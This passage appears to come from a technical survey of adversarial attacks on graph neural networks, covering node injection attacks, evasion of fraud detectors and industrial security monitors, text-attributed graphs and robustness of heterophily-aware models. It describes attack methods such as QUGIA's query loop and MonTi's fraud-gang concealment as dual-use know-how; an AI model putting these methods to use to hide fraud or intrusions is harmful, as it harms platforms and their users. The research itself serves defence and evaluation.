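If dissimilarity gives the injected nodes away, the attacker can include similarity in the objective. The paper calls its version the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). The attacker minimises

L_atk − λ · (average of hᵤ over the injected nodes)

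L_atk is the usual attack loss, and λ sets the weight given to similarity. In the table above, λ = 0 leads to the last row, and a large λ keeps the injected node close to the first row. A strict ban on dissimilar edges would not work as well, because ordinary optimisation makes every injected node dissimilar, and the ban would then remove all of them.

HAO can be added to almost any injection attack. The paper combined it with TDGIA and with PGD, which links the new nodes at random and optimises only their features. It also introduced AGIA, which uses gradients to choose edges, and ATDGIA, a variant of TDGIA that prioritises targets whose labels the surrogate still predicts correctly but with little confidence. All were evasion attacks on test nodes the models had not seen during training. For each attack, the table shows the accuracy on Cora, in percent, of the homophily-based defence that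 did best.

| Attack | Without HAO | With HAO |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1 | 52.6 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 57.0 |
| AGIA | 83.4 | 47.2 |
| ATDGIA | 83.1 | 42.2 |

Without any attack, the best of these defences reached 85.7%. With HAO, all four attacks pushed the defences below the 61.8% reached by the MLP baseline, which ignores the graph. The strongest HAO attack also pushed them below the MLP on Citeseer, ogbn-arxiv and a network of computer products.

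The paper also tested stronger defences that add layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation, and adversarial training. These did much better on Cora, where the best kept 75% to 80% accuracy under the HAO attacks, compared with 87.3% on the clean graph. HAO therefore defeats defences that rely on similarity alone, but a model that combines several methods still benefits from the edges.

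HAO also weakens the attack when the model has no filter, because a node that resembles its neighbours does less harm. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, measured this effect on three undefended GNNs. When the attacker injected new nodes equal to 5% of Cora, the models scored 0.899 under TDGIA and 0.929 under TDGIA with HAO. Ordinary accuracy on Cora does not get this high, so the scores are probably relative to what the models got right before the attack. If so, HAO reduced the damage from about 10% of predictions to 7% on Cora, and from about 5% to 1.5% on Citeseer. HAO's effect on AGIA was negligible on Cora.

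An attacker who does not know whether the owner uses a filter has to weigh this loss against the gain. Averaged over all the models in the HAO paper, defended and undefended, HAO lowered accuracy on Cora by a further 1.6 points for TDGIA and 6.3 points for AGIA, much less than one would expect from the table.

### Attacks that only query the model

All the attacks since AFGSM rely on a surrogate, and they weaken if the victim works differently. Several newer attacks query the victim itself. The one by Liu and colleagues, QUGIA, also tries to avoid HAO's trade-off. It starts with a copy of a real node and changes as little as possible:

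1. Pick the test node with the most neighbours in the test set. Link a new node to it and to some of those neighbours.
2. Give the new node the same features as the chosen node.
3. Switch a fixed number K of feature entries to the opposite end of their range, and query the victim.
4. Keep the new features if the combined margin of the affected nodes fell. Otherwise go back to the previous ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model misclassifies all the affected nodes or the attacker reaches the maximum number of trials.

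The program records which entries it has tried and how the loss changed, and uses these records to decide which to switch next. It explores widely at first and later concentrates on entries it has already selected. Because at most K entries differ from a real node's features, the new node stays similar to its neighbours without any extra term in the objective.

The next table compares QUGIA with the other attacks on Cora, again with 5% new nodes. The first column is the average over three undefended GNNs, and the second is the average over GNNGuard and two similar defences.

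| Attack | Undefended | Homophily-based defences |
|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 0.899 | 0.984 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 0.929 | 0.909 |
| ATDGIA with HAO | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| QUGIA | 0.815 | 0.818 |

QUGIA did about twice as much damage as the best HAO attack against the defended models, and the defences gave almost no protection against it. The pattern was similar on ogbn-arxiv, where the scores under QUGIA were 0.778 and 0.765. Liu and colleagues did not include adversarially trained models in this comparison, although these had held up best against HAO.

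The attack needs a lot of access. Each trial in step 3 is a new query, for which the victim must classify a graph that already contains the fake node. With 135 new nodes (5% of Cora) and 100 trials each, the attacker would send up to 13,500 queries, though the paper's main text does not report the actual number. A shop or social network could notice an account whose profile changes a hundred times. QUGIA also needs the victim's class scores and takes as input the test nodes' true labels, which a real attacker would often have to guess.

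*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) presents TIRBA, which returns to one new node and one edge per target. A neural network proposes the new node's features, and the attacker then queries the victim. The reward is the rise in the loss for the victim's original prediction, so TIRBA does not need the true labels. To narrow the search, it steers the features towards the average features of the target's second most likely class. In tests, removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component.

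The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| Random node | 23.7 | 37.0 | 62.8 |
| TDGIA | 28.6 | 41.2 | 70.0 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 88.8 |

TIRBA was the strongest attack on all three graphs, but its method accounted for less than half of the damage on PubMed. A random node alone raised the error there by 39 points, and TIRBA added another 26. On Cora, a random node had little effect, and nearly all of the damage came from the learned features. The injected node's single edge always goes to the target, so TIRBA chose only the node's features in these tests.

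The paper says the number of queries is limited but gives no figure. It also does not test TIRBA against a similarity filter. TIRBA's guidance pulls the new node towards a different class from the target's, and similarity filters are designed to detect that kind of difference.

Other recent attacks try to make injection either faster or harder to detect. *PEANUT* (2026) constructs new nodes directly from the victim model's internal representations of the nodes, without a surrogate model or reinforcement learning. This makes the attack fast, but few outsiders could obtain those representations. It was most effective against models that rely heavily on each node's immediate neighbourhood. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind HAO from single nodes to the whole graph, training the attack to produce nodes and links that fit the graph's overall patterns as well as their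 own surroundings.

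## Attacks on fraud detectors, security monitors and graphs of text documents

The injection attacks described so far mostly make models misclassify papers and posts, and any wrong class counts as a success. In an application, the attacker usually wants a particular error, such as a fraudulent review being classified as genuine. A fake node also has to be something the system would accept, such as a review, a device or a readable document.

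### Gangs of fraudsters

Fraudsters often work in groups and want to hide several members at once. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) builds three test cases around such gangs, one each with news articles, Yelp reviews and medical insurance claims from a real insurer as nodes. In the news graph, an edge joins two articles if several of the same users tweeted both. The researchers formed the gangs themselves by grouping known frauds that shared metadata or links.

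The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels, trains a surrogate model, and injects nodes after the owner has trained the detector. A gang may add fake nodes equal to 5% of the combined number of its members and their direct neighbours (20% for insurance), with a minimum of one and a maximum set by the average gang. A second limit covers the total number of new edges.

Most earlier attacks inject nodes one at a time and give each the same number of edges. MonTi uses a transformer to process gang members, nearby nodes and fake nodes together, and generates the features and edges of all the fake nodes in one step. Each fake node gets an edge to a gang member, and the remaining edges go wherever the model scores them highest, so some fake nodes may have many more edges than others.

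The attacked models included three GNNs designed for fraud graphs, which often lack homophily. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which neighbours to use, and GAGA combines neighbours in groups. The table gives the percentage of frauds each detector missed when the surrogate was an ordinary GCN.

| Graph | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 88.4 |
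| News | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| News | GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 |
| Yelp | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Yelp | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 94.2 |
| Yelp | GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| Insurance | GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 |

The results vary widely. On the news graph, two of the detectors missed about half of the frauds before any attack. On the insurance graph, MonTi raised the miss rates of CARE-GNN and PC-GNN by less than four percentage points, but it raised the miss rate of an ordinary GCN from 27.7% to 99.5%.

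Part of the damage on the news graph requires no optimised features. When Choi and colleagues gave the fake nodes the features of random real articles, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the frauds. GAGA missed 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack in the same test, so the optimised features mattered much more against GAGA.

Large gangs were easier to hide. MonTi raised CARE-GNN's miss rate on the news graph from 48% to 59% where B was at most 10, and from 55% to 99% where B was above 1,000. But the budget also grows with B, and under the formula every gang in the smallest group could inject only one node. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of gang size from that of extra fake nodes.

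On Yelp, CARE-GNN missed 55.6% of the frauds when the surrogate was a GCN but only 31.9% when the surrogate was another CARE-GNN. This is surprising because a surrogate of the same type as the victim should guide the attack better. Perhaps CARE-GNN's selection of neighbours produces misleading gradients, much as GNNGuard's threshold hides gradients. Testing with only matching surrogates would have made the detector look safer than it is.

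Choi and colleagues suggest that defenders look for groups in the neighbourhood of a suspicious node, instead of judging each node separately, but they did not test this. They also used only one type of edge per graph, whereas a real review site could link reviews by author, product and date.

### Fake devices in industrial networks

Companies and utilities can use GNNs to monitor networks of devices, for example to classify equipment or detect faults. An intruder might register a fake sensor or gateway, but access rules usually limit what a new device can connect to. In *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems*, Liang, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore allow each injected node a single edge.

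The SEGIA attack generates a fake node's features from a sample of the real nodes around the targets. Its surrogate is the usual linear GCN with the edges between dissimilar nodes removed, so the attack optimises against a similarity filter. Like HAO, its objective also rewards similarity between a fake node and the node it links to.

Despite the paper's title, the experiments use no industrial data. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified on three standard graphs when the defense is GNNGuard or FLAG, a form of adversarial training on node features.

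| Graph | Defence | No attack | Best other attack | SEGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products (sample) | GNNGuard | 20.1 | 39.2 | 75.9 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | FLAG | 31.1 | 40.1 | 79.1 |
| Reddit (sample) | GNNGuard | 18.4 | 52.2 | 75.7 |
| Reddit (sample) | FLAG | 12.8 | 36.4 | 79.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GNNGuard | 29.1 | 50.6 | 73.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | FLAG | 35.6 | 54.5 | 84.4 |

SEGIA was much stronger than the other attacks, some of which used many more edges. However, there was one injected node for every five real ones on all three graphs. The paper describes an intruder who compromises a few devices, but at this rate the intruder would have to add 2,000 fake devices to a plant with 10,000 real ones, which a simple inventory check should reveal.

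Liang and colleagues tested smaller budgets only on undefended models. With 1% new nodes on Cora, SEGIA lowered the score to 0.877, compared with 0.956 for QUGIA, the query-based attack described earlier. With 5%, both attacks lowered it to about 0.82. The scores for the older attacks match those Liu and colleagues had published, so the comparison is fair only if SEGIA ran under the same conditions.

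Using a single edge makes SEGIA weaker on dense graphs, where one false neighbour has little effect on the average. On a network of Amazon computer products with an average degree of about 36, GNNGuard misclassified only 8.4% of the targets under SEGIA. Liang and colleagues argue that industrial networks are often sparse, because operators divide them into separate segments. If so, a sensor with one link would be far more exposed than a gateway with hundreds. The experiments also count every error equally, so they are a poor measure of missed alarms, although a plant operator would worry most about a compromised device that is classified as healthy.

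### Why a harmful vector may match no readable text

Most injection attacks optimise a fake node's feature vector directly. But an attacker who uploads a fake paper or review supplies text, which the graph owner's software converts into a vector. The attacker therefore needs a text that produces the harmful vector, and such a text may not exist.

If the features record which words occur, every vector of zeros and ones corresponds to a list of words, although the list may not make a sensible abstract. Modern systems more often use a language model to encode the meaning of a text as several hundred numbers. The encoder GTR always produces a vector of length 1, but the usual limit on each feature entry permits much longer ones. For example, 768 entries between −0.2 and 0.2 can form a vector of length 5.5, which no text can produce. Even among vectors of length 1, real texts occupy only a small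 region with no known boundary, and ordinary optimisation does nothing to keep a vector inside it.

In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much less effective an attack becomes when its nodes must carry real text. They tried two simple approaches as evasion attacks on a GCN that used GTR features. The first optimised a vector of length 1 and then used Vec2Text to turn it into text. Vec2Text works well for vectors of normal text, but here the average cosine similarity between the new text's vector and the intended one was only 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed. Adding HAO raised these figures to 0.67 and 0.59 because it pulls the fake nodes towards real ones, but the text was still incoherent.

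The second approach used GPT-3.5 to write text, such as a paper unlike its neighbours, a paper on an unrelated subject like sport, or one that mixed several of the graph's topics. This text was readable but did little harm. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent. Both text attacks choose edges by the same method. The reconstructed text comes from the version with HAO, and the written text is the kind that is unlike its neighbours. The third column shows the strongest attack that inserts vectors directly.

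| Graph | No attack | Vectors inserted directly | Reconstructed text | Text written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 80.8 |
| Citeseer | 75.9 | 21.5 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| PubMed | 87.9 | 38.3 | 58.6 | 77.5 |

On Cora, the direct attack lowered the model's performance by 56 points, compared with about 6 for the attack using readable text. Results from injection attacks in which the attacker chooses features freely can therefore greatly overstate the threat to a system that accepts only text.

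Lei and colleagues also propose WTGIA, an attack that returns to word-based features. It selects useful words and has a language model write a passage around them, which gave a better balance between damage and readability. But the attack transfers poorly when the owner uses a different text encoder, and an outsider would rarely know which encoder the owner uses. Owners can also defend themselves by using a language model to make the predictions.

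### GraphTextack: borrowing the features of real nodes

An attacker can also avoid the problem by reusing features that already belong to real text. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) does this in a poisoning attack on GNNs that take their node features from a language model. The attack needs no surrogate model, but it queries the victim model for class probabilities.

Like EvA, GraphTextack uses an evolutionary search. Each candidate consists of a set of edges for a new node and a class from which to sample the node's features. The program scores a candidate by

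α · (average change in confidence) + β · PageRank

where the first term covers all nodes within two steps of the new node, and PageRank measures how central the new node is. The score can only stand in for the real goal, since the attacker cannot see how the model will behave after retraining. It is also crude, because a node that becomes more confident in its correct class counts as much as one that becomes less confident. Removing the confidence term weakened the attack on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, by more than five points at the largest budget. Removing PageRank made a difference of only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

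The table gives the accuracy of One-for-all, a model that combines a language model's features with a GNN. The percentages in the headings are the number of injected nodes relative to the graph's size.

| Graph | No attack | GraphTextack, 1% | GraphTextack, 5% | Best other attack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95 | 73.99 | 62.02 | 62.59 |
| PubMed | 71.65 | 60.78 | 42.05 | 43.10 |
| WikiCS | 76.31 | 71.69 | 61.35 | 60.95 |
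| ogbn-arxiv | 75.44 | 71.95 | 66.61 | 66.67 |
| ogbn-products (sample) | 83.51 | 78.99 | 69.05 | 69.51 |

GraphTextack did a lot of damage, but hardly more than the best alternative. The strongest rival varied by graph, and on WikiCS, WTGIA slightly beat GraphTextack. However, GraphTextack came first or close to first on every graph without a surrogate model, and took less time on average.

The small training set may again partly explain the large drop on PubMed, since a 5% budget adds nearly 1,000 nodes to a graph whose default split usually has only 60 labelled papers.

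Attacks on the text alone were weaker, even though they could alter the text of every node. The strongest lowered accuracy to 74.4% on Cora and had no effect on PubMed. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra take this as a reason to attack text and structure together. However, GraphTextack generates no new text, so an attacker would still need a document with the sampled features. The attacker could copy an existing document, but the owner could easily search for duplicates.

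### Do better text features reduce the reliance on neighbours?

False citations should matter less to a model that can tell a paper's topic from its abstract. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tested this with all 24 combinations of eight language-model encoders and three GNNs. It compared them with the same GNNs using simple features based on word counts or word vectors.

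One of the best encoders was TAPE, in which GPT-3.5 writes an explanation of each text and a smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, converts the text and explanation into features. The next table gives the share of its clean accuracy that each model lost after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. GraphSAGE is a GNN that keeps a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours.

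| Graph | GCN, simple features | GCN, TAPE | GraphSAGE, simple features | GraphSAGE, TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.9% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| PubMed | 14.0% | 8.8% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| ogbn-products (sample) | 3.3% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Tape-arxiv23 (sample) | 11.6% | 4.2% | 8.4% | 0.9% |

TAPE reduced the loss in every case, and almost eliminated it for GraphSAGE on three of the four graphs. GraphSAGE probably benefited more than the GCN because it can learn to rely more on a node's own text, which the GCN's fixed averaging weights do not allow.

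Other encoders helped less. On PubMed, a GCN with features from LLaMA-2, a general language model, lost 16.9% of its accuracy, more than with simple features. TAPE and E5-Large, the two most robust encoders overall, separated the classes much more clearly. On PubMed, 92% of the papers with the most similar TAPE features to a given paper shared its class, compared with 76% for simple features. With such features, much of the classification is done before the GNN uses any edges.

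The encoders might also have seen the older datasets during training. To check this, the researchers included Tape-arxiv23, a network of papers from 2023 or later, and varied how much test data E5-Large saw during fine-tuning. More overlap raised accuracy under attack but hardly changed the relative loss of accuracy, so leaked labels do not explain the robustness.

The attacks were also fairly mild because the attacker did not know the victim model and could not adapt the edges to its encoder. In addition, the targeted tests used only nodes with more than ten links and allowed at most five changes, so real neighbours always outnumbered false ones. Even so, Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 58.2% with simple features and 67.6% with the best encoder.

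Better features also improve similarity filters. The same study removed edges between nodes with dissimilar language-model features. After Metattack on PubMed, this filter raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above its accuracy on the clean graph. On Cora, the filter made no difference. However, none of these attacks was adapted to the filter.

### The ten-dataset comparison

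*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary GNNs, robust GNNs and language models adapted to graphs on ten datasets covering citations, web links, social networks and online shopping. The structure attacks changed 20% of the edges after training or 30% before it. The text attacks replaced the entire texts of 40% of the test nodes or 80% of the training nodes with text generated by a language model.

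Models that resisted false edges tended to be vulnerable to false text, and vice versa. GNNGuard was among the best models against edges changed after training, once it used features from a modern encoder, but it did poorly when the attacker replaced the texts of test nodes. A plain GCN did well against replaced texts because averaging over neighbours dilutes a node's false text. A language model fine-tuned to read a node's text together with its neighbours' texts showed the same pattern as GNNGuard.

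This seems to contradict the March 2026 study, which found that GNNs with better text features resisted attacks on both edges and text. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacks. The text attacks in the March 2026 study added typos, replaced words or rephrased sentences in the training texts, and mostly preserved the meaning. Replacing the whole text of a test node, by contrast, removes the information that a text-reliant model needs. The two studies agree that GNNs cope fairly well with altered training texts. In the ten-dataset comparison, the fine-tuned language model lost 25% on Citeseer when the attacker replaced training texts, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%.

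GraphTextack's results are harder to reconcile with the robustness reported in the March 2026 study. On PubMed, One-for-all's accuracy fell to 42% under GraphTextack, while a GCN with TAPE kept 85% under Metattack. But One-for-all was already more than 20 points less accurate on the clean graph, and GraphTextack could inject nodes and query the model it was attacking. A model's robustness to edges chosen against another model is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can test each change on it directly.

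How well text can replace neighbours also depends on the dataset. Lei, Yi and colleagues found that neighbours added little to the fine-tuned language model's accuracy on PubMed but a lot on two networks of Amazon products, Computer and Photo. When the edges changed, models that were otherwise fairly robust lost little accuracy on PubMed and much more on the product networks. Better text features therefore reduce the reliance on neighbours mainly where the text is nearly enough to determine the class.

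The same paper proposes SFT-auto, a language model that first selects which source of information to use. Its training data includes some nodes with text from another class, which it learns to label as attacked. At test time, it ignores the text of any node it flags and classifies the node from its neighbours. If a node's text looks normal but differs from most of its neighbours' texts, it drops the dissimilar neighbours instead. This rule still assumes homophily. SFT-auto's performance was more balanced across the two kinds of attack than that of any other model compared. A version with a GCN in place of the language model was far worse at detecting false texts.

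## Models that do not assume neighbours are alike

Some models designed for heterophilous graphs keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours', whereas a GCN averages them together. If a GCN is easy to attack because it assumes homophily, these models should be harder to attack, even on a homophilous graph like Cora. Zhu and colleagues tested this and found that it holds for some of these models but hardly at all for others.

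### Keeping a node's own features separate

In a GCN layer, the weight matrix multiplies the finished average, so training cannot treat a node's own features differently from its neighbours'. GraphSAGE can. If rᵥ is the current representation of node v and mᵥ is the mean of its neighbours' representations, the next layer computes

rᵥ ← σ( [rᵥ, mᵥ] · W )

where the brackets join the two vectors end to end and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. One half of W applies to the node and the other half to its neighbours. Training can shrink the second half if neighbours are uninformative, or reverse its signs if they usually belong to other classes.

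Three other models reach the same separation differently:

- H2GCN stores the representation based on a node's own features and those from each round of averaging, and classifies the node from all of them together.
- APPNP first predicts every node's class from its own features. It then repeatedly averages these predictions over the graph, R ← (1 − α)ÂR + αR⁽⁰⁾, where R⁽⁰⁾ holds the original predictions and α is their share at each step.
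- CPGNN also starts from such predictions, but updates them by R ← R⁽⁰⁾ + ARH. The learned matrix H describes how strongly a neighbour in one class suggests each of the other classes.

A structure attack does not change the feature matrix X, so a node's own features enter all these models intact, no matter how many false edges the node gains. In a plain average, however, each false edge also reduces the node's own weight, for example from 1/4 to 1/5. GraphSAGE loses some of this protection in its second layer, because a node's "own" representation there already includes information from its neighbours. H2GCN, APPNP and CPGNN go back to the original features or predictions. Poisoning can still damage the learned weights of any of these models.

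### A larger weight on the node itself

Node v from the earlier example has the feature +1, two neighbours with +1 and one with −1. Suppose the model gives v's own feature a fixed weight α and the average of its neighbours the weight 1 − α. After k false edges to nodes with the feature −1, the result is

α + (1 − α)(1 − k)/(3 + k)

| False edges k | Plain average | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
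| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.57 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

When α is 0.4, it takes ten false edges instead of three to change the prediction. When α is 0.5 or more, no number of false edges is enough, because the neighbours' average can never fall below −1. A single neighbour with an extreme value can still change the prediction. Its value has to be below −2 with the plain average and below −5 with α = 0.5, so the larger weight makes the attack harder without changing the breakdown point.

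The larger weight on a node's own feature can also cause mistakes without any attack. Suppose a node of the first class has a misleading feature of −1, while its three neighbours all have +1. The plain average is 0.5, which gives the correct class. With α = 0.6 the result is −0.2, which gives the wrong class.

Theorem 3 of Zhu and colleagues extends the comparison to any number of classes C. It concerns two linear layers, each with weights that fit the clean graph perfectly. The first takes the plain average, and the second computes

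((1 − α)Ā + αI) X W

where Ā averages over the neighbours alone. Under the conditions of their first theorem, suppose that h > 1/C and α > 1/(1 + dₐ), where dₐ is the degree of the gambit, the other node in the edge change. A harmful change then raises the attack loss strictly less in the second layer than in the first. If the target has the same degree as the gambit, 1/(1 + dₐ) is exactly the weight that the plain average gives to the target itself.

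In the proof, adding one unlike neighbour lowers the margin by

(1 − α)(C − 1) / ( dₐ · [ C(h + α(1 − h)) − 1 ] )

Raising α makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger. With values close to Cora's (seven classes, h = 0.8 and four neighbours), the margin starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 for α = 0.2 (the plain average), by 0.14 for α = 0.5 and by 0.05 for α = 0.8.

The theorem treats α as given. A model that learns its own weights may not end up with a large α, and training on a homophilous graph does little to favour one, because the neighbours are informative.

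### Results under Nettack and Metattack

Zhu and colleagues poisoned five graphs with Nettack, limiting the changes for each target to its number of links. They chose targets at random, because choosing only nodes that a GCN classifies correctly would favour the GCN. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly after the attack, with the figure for the clean graph in brackets.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | FB100 | Snap Patents |
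|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.3 (82.8) | 20.6 (72.8) | 5.6 (85.0) | 0.0 (56.1) | 2.2 (30.6) |
| GPRGNN | 21.7 (82.2) | 24.4 (67.8) | 13.9 (85.6) | 2.8 (56.7) | 4.4 (27.8) |
| FAGCN | 26.1 (83.3) | 25.6 (70.6) | 27.8 (86.7) | 6.1 (58.3) | 8.3 (29.4) |
| GraphSAGE | 36.7 (82.2) | 31.7 (70.6) | 33.3 (84.4) | 33.9 (60.0) | 16.7 (24.4) |
| H2GCN | 38.9 (82.8) | 27.2 (69.4) | 44.4 (87.8) | 27.8 (60.6) | 12.8 (30.0) |
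| CPGNN | 47.2 (81.7) | 40.6 (73.3) | 60.0 (82.8) | 49.4 (66.1) | 21.7 (28.9) |
| APPNP | 58.3 (72.2) | 56.1 (68.3) | 79.4 (86.7) | 36.7 (58.9) | 25.0 (28.3) |
| GNNGuard | 58.3 (77.2) | 59.4 (67.8) | 73.9 (82.8) | 0.6 (67.2) | 9.4 (28.3) |
| GraphSAGE with SVD | 71.7 (77.2) | 67.8 (70.0) | 81.1 (84.4) | 60.0 (60.0) | 26.7 (27.2) |
| MLP | 64.4 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

Every model with a separate term for the node itself did better than the GCN, but the improvement ranged from 3 to 40 points on Cora. GPRGNN and FAGCN gained least. Both can learn how to combine a node with its neighbours, and FAGCN can give a neighbour a negative weight, but ordinary training apparently does not make them rely enough on the node's own features. This fits the earlier finding that GPRGNN became much more robust when Gosch and colleagues trained it against attacks.

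APPNP was the most robust of the models without an added defence on four of the five graphs, but its clean accuracy over all of Cora's test papers was only 72.9%, about ten points below the GCN's 83.1% and closer to the MLP's 64.6%. Its setting of α probably gave the neighbours little influence. GraphSAGE and H2GCN stayed within a point of the GCN, and CPGNN was 2.4 points below it. CPGNN therefore offered the best compromise on Cora, with far more protection than GraphSAGE and only a small loss of accuracy.

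Adding the low-rank approximation from GCN-SVD to GraphSAGE raised accuracy on the Cora targets to 71.7%, compared with 53.3% for GCN-SVD, but lowered clean accuracy over all test papers to 77.5%. GNNGuard matched APPNP on Cora but classified almost none of the FB100 targets correctly after the attack, as expected of a similarity filter on a graph with almost no homophily.

On Citeseer and Snap Patents, the MLP, which ignores edges, beat every GNN that Zhu and colleagues tested. On PubMed it tied with the best GNN, H2GCN with SVD. A GNN clearly beat it only on Cora. *TrustGLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern among language models that classify nodes in graphs. Models that relied more on edges were more vulnerable to changes in them, while GraphPrompter lost only 0.98% of its accuracy on ogbn-products under a global PR-BCD attack.

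Under Metattack, with 20% of Cora's edges changed, the GCN's accuracy over all test papers fell to 32.0%. GraphSAGE reached 54.7% and CPGNN 74.6%, about the same as GNNGuard and ten points above the MLP. Flexibility alone again did not ensure robustness, since GPRGNN reached only 35.3% on Citeseer, compared with 49.4% for the GCN. When Zhu and colleagues used Metattack for evasion instead, most models lost less than two points and the separate design made no clear difference.

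Both attacks used a surrogate similar to a GCN to choose their edges, so these are static tests for all the other models. The results for SVD are the least certain, because GCN-SVD later failed badly under the adaptive attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues. GraphSAGE could still use the node's own features under an adaptive attack, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much that would help.

### Which edges do harm on a heterophilous graph

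On a homophilous graph, a harmful change always makes a node's neighbourhood less like the node. Zhu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that on a heterophilous graph a harmful change can make the neighbourhood more like the node, depending on the degree d of the target and the degree dₐ of the gambit. The other conditions are the same as in their first theorem.

- If d ≤ C − 2, only changes that increase heterophily harm the target, whatever the values of dₐ and h.
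- If d is larger but dₐ is below (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2), the same holds.
- If dₐ is at or above that threshold, and h is below [dₐ(d − C + 2) − (d + 2)(C − 1)] / [(d + 1)C·dₐ], only changes that reduce heterophily do harm.

The gambit's degree matters because a two-layer model also passes on the gambit's average. Take the earlier graph in which +1 nodes link only to −1 nodes. A first-class node with a neighbours then has an average of

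(1 − a)/(1 + a)

which is 1 if it has no neighbours, 0 if it has one and −0.8 if it has nine. The real neighbours of a first-class target belong to the second class, but they are surrounded by first-class nodes and so pass on positive averages. Linking the target to a well-connected node of its own class therefore supplies evidence for the wrong class. An unlike node with no other links does harm too, because it passes on mainly its own feature.

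The reversal requires conditions that are unusual in the graphs used in the experiments. FB100's homophily ratio is just above the level expected by chance, so the theorem for homophilous graphs applies instead. In Snap Patents, which has five classes and h = 0.134, a target with 11 links or fewer cannot meet the conditions, and one with 20 links would need a gambit with at least 31 links. The average patent in the sample has about five links.

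Zhu and colleagues checked the theorem with Nettack, again limited to one change per target. All 112 effective changes on FB100 and all 51 on Snap Patents were edge additions. The new edges joined nodes with different true labels in 50% of cases on FB100 and 65% on Snap Patents. Random edges would do so in roughly 50% and 80% of cases if the classes were equally large. But every new edge joined nodes for which a GCN had predicted different classes on the clean graph.

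The predicted classes are the relevant ones because the GCN misclassifies almost half of FB100's test nodes and nearly three quarters of those in Snap Patents. The model can classify a node of the target's own class as a member of another class. However, we would expect this preference from Nettack's GCN-like surrogate. Nearly all the chosen gambits had only one or two links, and none had more than five, so the experiment supports the part of the theorem about low-degree gambits but does not test the reversal.

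### Comparing neighbourhoods instead of nodes

Zhu and Ai (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, found that Squirrel's homophily ratio rose under global attacks while the GNN's accuracy fell. On Chameleon, the false edges joined nodes whose own features were about as similar as those of genuine neighbours. But when they compared the combined features of each node's neighbours, the two ends of a false edge were much less alike than those of a genuine one.

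They also derive this preference from the attack loss of a linear GNN. The derivation is not a proof, because the formula multiplies the similarity of two nodes by the product of their prediction errors, which can be positive or negative. The measurements on Chameleon are stronger evidence, and they also show a further weakness of GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, which compare only the two nodes on an edge.

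Zhu and Ai's model, NSPGNN, links each node to the nodes with the most similar neighbourhoods and averages over those. It also builds a second graph that links nodes with the least similar neighbourhoods, and pushes their representations apart. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after poisoning with the version of PGD that retrains the model during the attack.

| Graph and share of edges changed | GPRGNN | FAGCN | H2GCN | NSPGNN |
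|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, none | 71.0 | 69.9 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| Chameleon, 5% | 51.7 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 60.3 |
| Chameleon, 25% | 38.4 | 34.5 | 41.4 | 53.1 |
| Squirrel, none | 51.3 | 52.6 | 34.4 | 62.2 |
| Squirrel, 5% | 34.5 | 33.5 | 28.2 | 48.3 |
| Squirrel, 25% | 30.5 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 41.5 |

Models designed for heterophily are evidently still vulnerable on heterophilous graphs. GPRGNN lost 19 points of accuracy on Chameleon when the attack changed 5% of the edges. NSPGNN was the most accurate model throughout, but on Squirrel it led by about ten points before the attack and lost nearly as much as GPRGNN at the 25% budget, so its advantage under attack there comes mainly from being a better classifier. On Chameleon, it did lose less than GPRGNN and FAGCN. An attacker who knew about NSPGNN would avoid dissimilar neighbourhoods, but Zhu and Ai did not test such an attack.

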